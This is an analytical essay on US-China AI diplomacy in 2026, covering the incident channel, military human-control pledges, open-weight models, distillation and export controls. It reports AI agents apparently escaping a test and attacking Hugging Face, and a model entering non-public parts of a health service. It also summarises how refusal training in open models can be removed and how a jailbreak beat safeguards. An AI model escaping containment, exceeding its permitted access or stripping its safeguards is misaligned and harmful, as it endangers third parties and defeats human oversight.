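American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Bessent said then that he wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

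Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. China's commerce ministry describes the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, both led by the two men, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent told CNBC he hoped to discuss protocols for runaway AI agents and for attacks by non-state groups. Asked about the July attack on Hugging Face, he blamed OpenAI's managers and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

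Xi came to Washington a few days later. After the summit on 24 September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by the end of November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The United States and China use different names for their AI dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Asked about the difference, the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Trump uses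 "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the two names probably cover the same technology. But Beijing would not confirm that it had agreed to Washington's term, even though the name is a minor matter.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He didn't say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI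 and strategic stability* (2026). China's public summary did not include his list of topics.

No federal law requires American developers to test their models before release, so testing is an odd subject for the United States to raise. China's checks before release are mostly for forbidden speech, so neither country has a system that does what Bessent has in mind.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, the last day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. That account also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" in the wider relationship. Neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces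 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent also described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but probably not the second.

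The two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The two could have written a similar sentence about military AI, so its absence suggests that they had not settled the wording or did not want to be held to it.

It is unclear whether officials also held the session of the AI dialogue due that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could use that meeting to write down the military understanding or settle rules for the incident channel, but neither government has publicly promised to do either. Trade will probably take up much of the time, because the two countries' truce on tariffs and minerals expires on 10 January 2027.

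### How the predictions fare

China agreed to talk about AI with the United States at three summits in one year, even though the US government says it is racing for dominance. The remote-access rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still greeted Trump at the airport. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the critics' prediction, that a bid for dominance makes a rival unwilling to talk at all.

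Bessent may still be wrong about the reason. American models were also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks led to one understanding on nuclear weapons and then stopped, so the lead alone can't explain why the talks revived in 2026. The visible danger had grown in the meantime. By May, Anthropic's Mythos model had revealed serious flaws in the software that banks and other companies use, and the Hugging Face attack followed in July. Beijing also had reasons unrelated to AI to keep Trump friendly, such as lower tariffs and fewer new export controls.

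Some Chinese commentators reverse Bessent's account, according to Asia Times, and say that Washington asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a third way a lead might help. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he says that Trump's confidence about being ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve the discussions. If he is right, the lead helps less by influencing Xi than by letting an American president talk without looking weak.

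The critics' case is stronger on what the talks have produced, since nobody has agreed to limit anything except, perhaps, the autonomy of weapons. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the September summit Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi urged safeguards. Urging them was easy for Xi, since China would gain if American laboratories slowed down. Even so, the United States held back for fear of giving up its lead, as the critics expect. After Shenzhen, Trump proposed that the two countries build safeguards together and in the same remarks repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

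Cooperation can also get in the way of dominance. Head Topics cites American reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before his trip, and quotes him as saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* reports that, under the trade truce, the administration had an understanding with Beijing that it would hold off on new technology curbs in return for a steady supply of critical minerals. China hawks in Congress therefore have their own reason to distrust the talks and to want chip limits in a statute that the president can't trade away.

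### An alert channel without rules

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed to. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese port's computers, Chinese officials who saw the intrusion would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. A prompt message from Washington, explaining that the agents had escaped and that the company was shutting them down, might prevent a retaliatory attack.

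For that to work, officials would have to know in advance when to send a message. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though the company found no sign that it had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the model had got into a Chinese service instead, American officials might have thought the incident too small to report, while Chinese officials who discovered it might have suspected espionage. A low threshold for reporting would avoid this, but each government would have to admit many embarrassing lapses.

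Neither government has said who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Bessent and He are economic officials, and a message about an attack on a power grid would need to reach military and intelligence officers within minutes. Rules for what follows an alert might require the sender to stop the agents, hand over records of what they did or pay for the damage, and might require the country that received the alert to hold back from retaliating for an agreed time. Without such rules, an alert would give the other side information but no assurance about what would happen next.

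### The hotline of 1963

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, and calls an AI hotline a step in the right direction. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, the best-known of their crisis contacts, and had it working by the end of August. It carried typed messages instead of voice calls so that nobody would have to respond to a hasty remark.

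Each side supplied the coding tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other's capital, so the two could communicate securely without revealing their best codes. In June 1967, when Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Bessent wants the AI channel to serve a similar purpose.

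In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and lead to war. Their hotline had by then operated for eight years without a written definition of which incidents to report, so the vagueness of the AI channel doesn't make it useless.

US-Soviet arms control is one test of whether rivals bargain only with the strong. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, the two agreed on a communications link. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. One case can't establish a rule, but it is hard to use this one to argue that a larger lead produces better arms control.

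The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in at least three ways. One is that governments owned and guarded the weapons, so they would usually learn of an accident quickly, while private companies run the most capable AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company says it did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report for a week. The two governments would therefore need to use the channel to ask questions as well as send alerts.

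A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, whereas an intrusion by AI agents looks much like any other hacking. A government could order an attack and then use the channel to call it an accident. Soviet leaders generally answered American calls, but China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023. The two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. China has withdrawn military contacts when angry, so a channel would be least reliable when the two countries most needed it.

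### Agreements that work without trust

Rivals can accept some kinds of cooperation even if each expects the other to cheat. The table shows what a country would lose if its rival cheated.

| | If the other side cheats | How a country could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | It gets a late or false warning, or none | It can compare the alert with what it sees in its own networks |
| Testing methods | It gives away know-how and gets little back | It can try the methods on its own models |
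| Human control of military decisions | It may react more slowly in battle | It can't see from outside whether a person approved an attack |
| Limits on training | It may lose its lead, or its chance to catch up | It needs to know where the chips are and what they are running |

Alerts are easy to accept because sending one usually helps the sender avoid retaliation for something it didn't intend. A country that gets no alert is in much the same position as it would be without the channel, unless it has come to take silence as proof of an attack.

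Testing methods are nearly as easy to cooperate on. Both governments want to know whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, and a good test works no matter who invented it. The details need care, because a test precise enough to measure this ability may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could slow even those.

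The military understanding is harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person would then approve each attack without really deciding anything, which would technically keep the promise. Both governments still have some reason to keep it, since no leader wants a computer to start a war.

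Limits on training, such as Amodei's speed limit, need verification because cheating would be valuable and hard to detect from outside. If both countries promised to slow the development of more capable models and only one did, the other could gain a decisive lead in the months before the cheating was discovered. Researchers have proposed ways to detect cheating sooner, including declared data centres, inspections and chips that record how they are used. Chan considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

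The contest over chips may be making that verification harder. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Location tracking could also help inspectors count chips under a treaty, but Beijing has treated it as a way to deny China compute. If export controls also lead Chinese developers to use more Huawei chips, fewer of their chips will contain an American tracking mechanism, and inspectors will have to rely on whatever China lets them see.

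## What the race framing does to openness

Verifying a limit on AI would require the United States and China to reveal things they now keep secret. The United States has not decided how open to be even with its own customers and allies. Trying to lead in AI gives it a reason to publish models, so that the world builds on American technology, but also a reason to restrict them, so that Chinese developers can't learn from them.

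Two Republican committee chairmen have acted on both reasons. In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the Select Committee on China, began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. In November they asked Trump to help American companies publish more models.

### The case for giving models away

The White House backed open models in the AI Action Plan, arguing that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and academic research. It wanted America to have leading open models, but left each developer free to decide what to publish. It recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to compute and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models.

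An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues for open-weight models by comparing them to open-source software. In the 1980s the prevailing belief was that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Programmers who shared their code proved otherwise, and their work now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. The comparison is loose, because people can adapt an open-weight model but can't easily improve it together. A programmer can read published code, find a mistake and send everyone the correction. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and developers seldom publish the training data behind them.

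Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. On a similar service run by Vercel, open-weight models handled 54 percent of tokens, the units of text that models process, on 25 August. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* attributes the surge in their use mainly to Chinese models. In 2025 researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that new Chinese open models received about 17 percent of downloads over a year, slightly more than American ones.

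The marketplace figures probably exaggerate the shift. Developers who use such services are looking for low prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Shares also vary from day to day, and the open-weight share on Vercel had been 62 percent three days earlier. The figures also count tokens rather than spending. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, 54 percent of the tokens would account for only about a tenth of the spending. Still, the figures show that developers who can easily switch often pick a Chinese model, including for American products. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

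China's gain from this is less clear. An American company that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in Virginia may pay Alibaba nothing, and it adds to demand for American compute. Garbarino and Moolenaar warn that Beijing wants to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. But a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing does, so users depend on China mainly for the next version. China's more lasting advantage may be that developers build their tools around Chinese models, which also spreads the answers those models give on Taiwan or Tiananmen.

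### The open-model bill and the November appeal

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) calls the world's leading open-weight model. The White House and Congress were soon considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models. American technology companies mostly opposed this. That month Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted a letter, signed by two dozen companies and groups, warning lawmakers against "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia has an interest in keeping these models available because it can sell chips to anyone who runs a free model, whoever made it.

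Republican Gabe Evans took a milder approach in the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. He introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it five days later. Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) describes two tasks for the Commerce Department:

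- *Promotion.* The department would find out what stops people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad.
- *Warning.* It would assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks to personal data, supply chains and accuracy, for censorship, for weak safeguards, and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would publish the results and compare the models' cost, performance and adoption with those of American ones.

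Evans says the bill would inform American companies about Chinese models without banning any. A fair comparison would be useful, because a small company can't test a model for hidden flaws itself. But Commerce would be promoting one set of products while grading their competitors, which gives readers a reason to doubt its grades. A terrorist could also use a detailed report on weapons risks to choose which free model to download.

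The bill's definition of an American model may be hard to apply. A "qualified" open model must come from US persons, and models from China or entities it controls don't count. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, reportedly built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. If an American company published a model built this way, it could plausibly claim to have developed an American model, and the Commerce Department would have to decide how much of the work must be American.

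The state-run Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting open models while publicising only the risks of foreign ones. The criticism is partly fair, since American models can also have weak safeguards. But China doesn't offer foreign models an open market either, since its filing rules apply to any chatbot available to the public there.

On 20 November, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, Garbarino and Moolenaar called on the government to let American developers of open-weight models use federal computing resources and to have agencies use the resulting models. This addresses a problem the Evans bill largely leaves alone, which is that a strong model is expensive to train and a developer that gives it away has to earn the money back elsewhere. Nvidia can do so by selling chips, but a start-up with nothing else to sell usually can't. It could afford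 to release its model if the government paid for its compute or became its first large customer. The Jerusalem Post lists only a few current American open-weight models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines.

The administration was also considering making American companies disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. It hoped to discourage companies from using them without imposing a ban that would anger industry or Beijing.

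### Copying a model by asking it questions

American officials say that Chinese companies became competitive partly by copying. In a memo on 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American models and promised to coordinate defences with AI companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). He was referring largely to distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest.

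Training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers takes surprisingly little data. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. One of these beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several math and coding tests. Anthropic says three Chinese companies took 16 million exchanges from its models, twenty times as many examples as DeepSeek used, so these could have helped the companies a good deal.

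But Alibaba and Meta had already trained their models on trillions of tokens of other text. Distillation can improve a good model much more easily than it can replace the compute and skill needed to build one. Anthropic's count also measures how much it thinks the companies took, not how much their models improved. DeepSeek told reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its web data may have included text from those models.

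Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, told Moolenaar's committee in April that Chinese companies steal because they can't match America's capital, talent and chips. If he is right, tighter chip limits will make copying more attractive. Other witnesses thought the committee had its priorities wrong. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which favours protecting domestic industry, reports that they put more emphasis on problems such as sales of chips and chipmaking machines than on copied models.

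The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April, a week after its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill covers only closed-source American models, and open-weight developers have already given away what it would protect.

The fear of copying has also made closed models harder for outsiders to check. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The full text would have been excellent material for distillation, but it would also have helped independent researchers see when a model was planning something its users didn't want.

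### The eighteen-day suspension

Until 2026, American export controls on AI mostly concerned chips and the machines that make them. That changed on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released two models. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected customers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a government letter ordered the company to stop every foreign national, in any country, from using two of its models, including its own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone because, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

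The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without such a workaround. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It now complained that the order had not followed principles of fair and fact-based regulation, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

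The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. American export law reaches widely because it can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Export official Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

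Commerce eased the limits on Mythos for some American companies and agencies on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

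The race framing doesn't fully explain the order. Officials cited the safeguards, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Lutnick spoke of strengthening "America's leadership in AI" only when he announced that access would return, though that goal could have justified either decision.

Critics said the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time. But it lasted eighteen days, and a frontier model takes months to build, so it can't explain the release of Kimi K3 soon afterwards. The damage to trust may last longer. A German bank that had built its software on Fable would have lost access to the model late on a Friday night because of a dispute between an American company and the US government. Neither Washington nor Beijing could have switched off a Chinese model the bank had downloaded, and anyone trying to sell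 the American AI stack abroad now has to address that difference.

### Chinese models in government and foreign researchers

Some limits on openness apply to AI from abroad. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would stop most federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. AIP's *No Adversarial AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Garbarino and Moolenaar have also investigated private companies' use of AI, starting with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. By July they were examining Chinese open-weight models in consumer platforms, business software and systems that hold sensitive data, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

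The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it sends customers' messages to DeepSeek's servers, the data may end up in China. If it runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, the data can stay on those computers, although the model may still give censored answers or write insecure code. The inquiry announced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) covers both uses, but a ban designed to keep data off DeepSeek's servers would be excessive for companies that run the weights themselves.

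Limits on people are harder to defend as a way to win. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, found that among researchers in the United States who wrote leading AI papers from 2022, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in America. Most Chinese-born researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 top Chinese-born AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

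Even so, in May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. That September Trump set a $100,000 fee for new applications for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, so the policy on students has been inconsistent. Hostility to immigration probably explains more of it than the race does.

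Screening people who work with a frontier model's weights is reasonable, because some researchers may carry secrets home. But a broad restriction on foreign researchers also sends talent to China. S.Res. 490 calls talent one of China's advantages, and a researcher the United States turns away may add to it.

### What happens once weights are public

Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening because Fable ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled or supervised. Moonshot can't do that with Kimi K3, because once people have copied a model's weights, nobody can delete every copy, even if someone discovers a month later that the model can help make a virus.

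The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland explain that when someone asks Fable about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system passes certain queries to a different model. Anyone who runs published weights can leave such a filter out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also be undone. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues gave 13 open chat models harmful and harmless requests and compared the models' average internal activity on each kind. In each model, they found a single pattern that accounted for the difference. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability.

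That experiment is also a good argument for open weights. Arditi and his colleagues could not have done it on a closed model without its developer's help, and it showed that this kind of safety training is shallow. Outsiders can use open weights to repeat each other's work, look for hidden behaviour and test claims that a company might prefer to leave untested.

Developers can make some dangerous abilities harder to restore. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. It could still use dangerous information given in a prompt. The method is less promising for limiting hacking skills, because it is hard to teach a model to write good software without teaching it where software fails.

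Current Chinese models offer weaker protection. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards in its September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. More recently, Garbarino told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that he was alarmed by reports that a Chinese open-weight model could match leading American ones at some tasks in finding software flaws. Both attackers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software can use that ability. A House draft described by Cybersecurity Dive would require AI companies to give those volunteers access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws, and would have congressional auditors examine how well companies protect their weights.

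When a free model with a given ability already exists, publishing another of the same strength adds little danger. This is the best safety argument for American open models, since people who would otherwise run a Chinese model might run one with better safeguards. But the same reasoning can lead each side to release slightly stronger models than the other. If an American company publishes a model slightly better than Kimi K3, Moonshot can publish one slightly better than that and point out that the added risk is small. After several rounds, both countries could have released models that neither would have been the first to publish.

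### Which kind of openness, and which kind of lead

Whether openness costs America its lead depends on what it opens and what it wants to lead in.

| What is open | Lead in the best models | Share of users worldwide | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model that free rivals already match | Small loss | Large gain | Little new danger, and outsiders can study it |
| Weights of the best model | Gives the lead away | Large gain | Nobody can recall it |
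| Paid access to a closed model | Some loss through distillation | Necessary for sales | The developer can watch for misuse and stop it |
| Research on how to build stronger models | Shortens the lead | Little effect | Dangerous abilities spread sooner |
| Jobs and visas for foreign researchers | Gain, with some risk of theft | Little effect | More people to work on safety |
| Reports of accidents | Little loss | Possibly more trust | Others can prepare |

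Moolenaar's positions are consistent if America publishes cheap models and guards its best ones. In the House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, he calls for keeping the weights of frontier models under American jurisdiction and describes them as the most "weaponizable" part of an AI system. But a cheap American model has to be nearly as good as Kimi K3 to attract users. If the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind, America would need to publish a model not much weaker than those it wants to guard.

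American laboratories already publish less about their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and design. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers for six months. These companies also compete with each other, so they would probably keep secrets even without a race against China. But secrecy about safety methods is much harder to justify than secrecy about capabilities, because a rival's accident could hurt everyone.

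Accident reports give away the least competitive advantage. When OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, competitors learned how its agents had escaped, which helps them prevent another escape but does little to help them build a better model. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. A developer could send sensitive details to the government without showing them to competitors.

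Another bipartisan bill would require developers to disclose more about how they built their models, including summaries of their training data and the computing power they used. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, the bill exempts "fully open-source" models, and Republican sponsor Mike Lawler argues that leading in innovation also means protecting consumers. These disclosures could help a rival slightly, but a broad summary of the training data is far less useful than the data itself.

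Freeing developers from state rules would have removed some of this openness. Saxena reports that the June discussion draft would have preempted a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Publishing such a summary takes little time, and reading it would not show Chinese companies how to train a better model.
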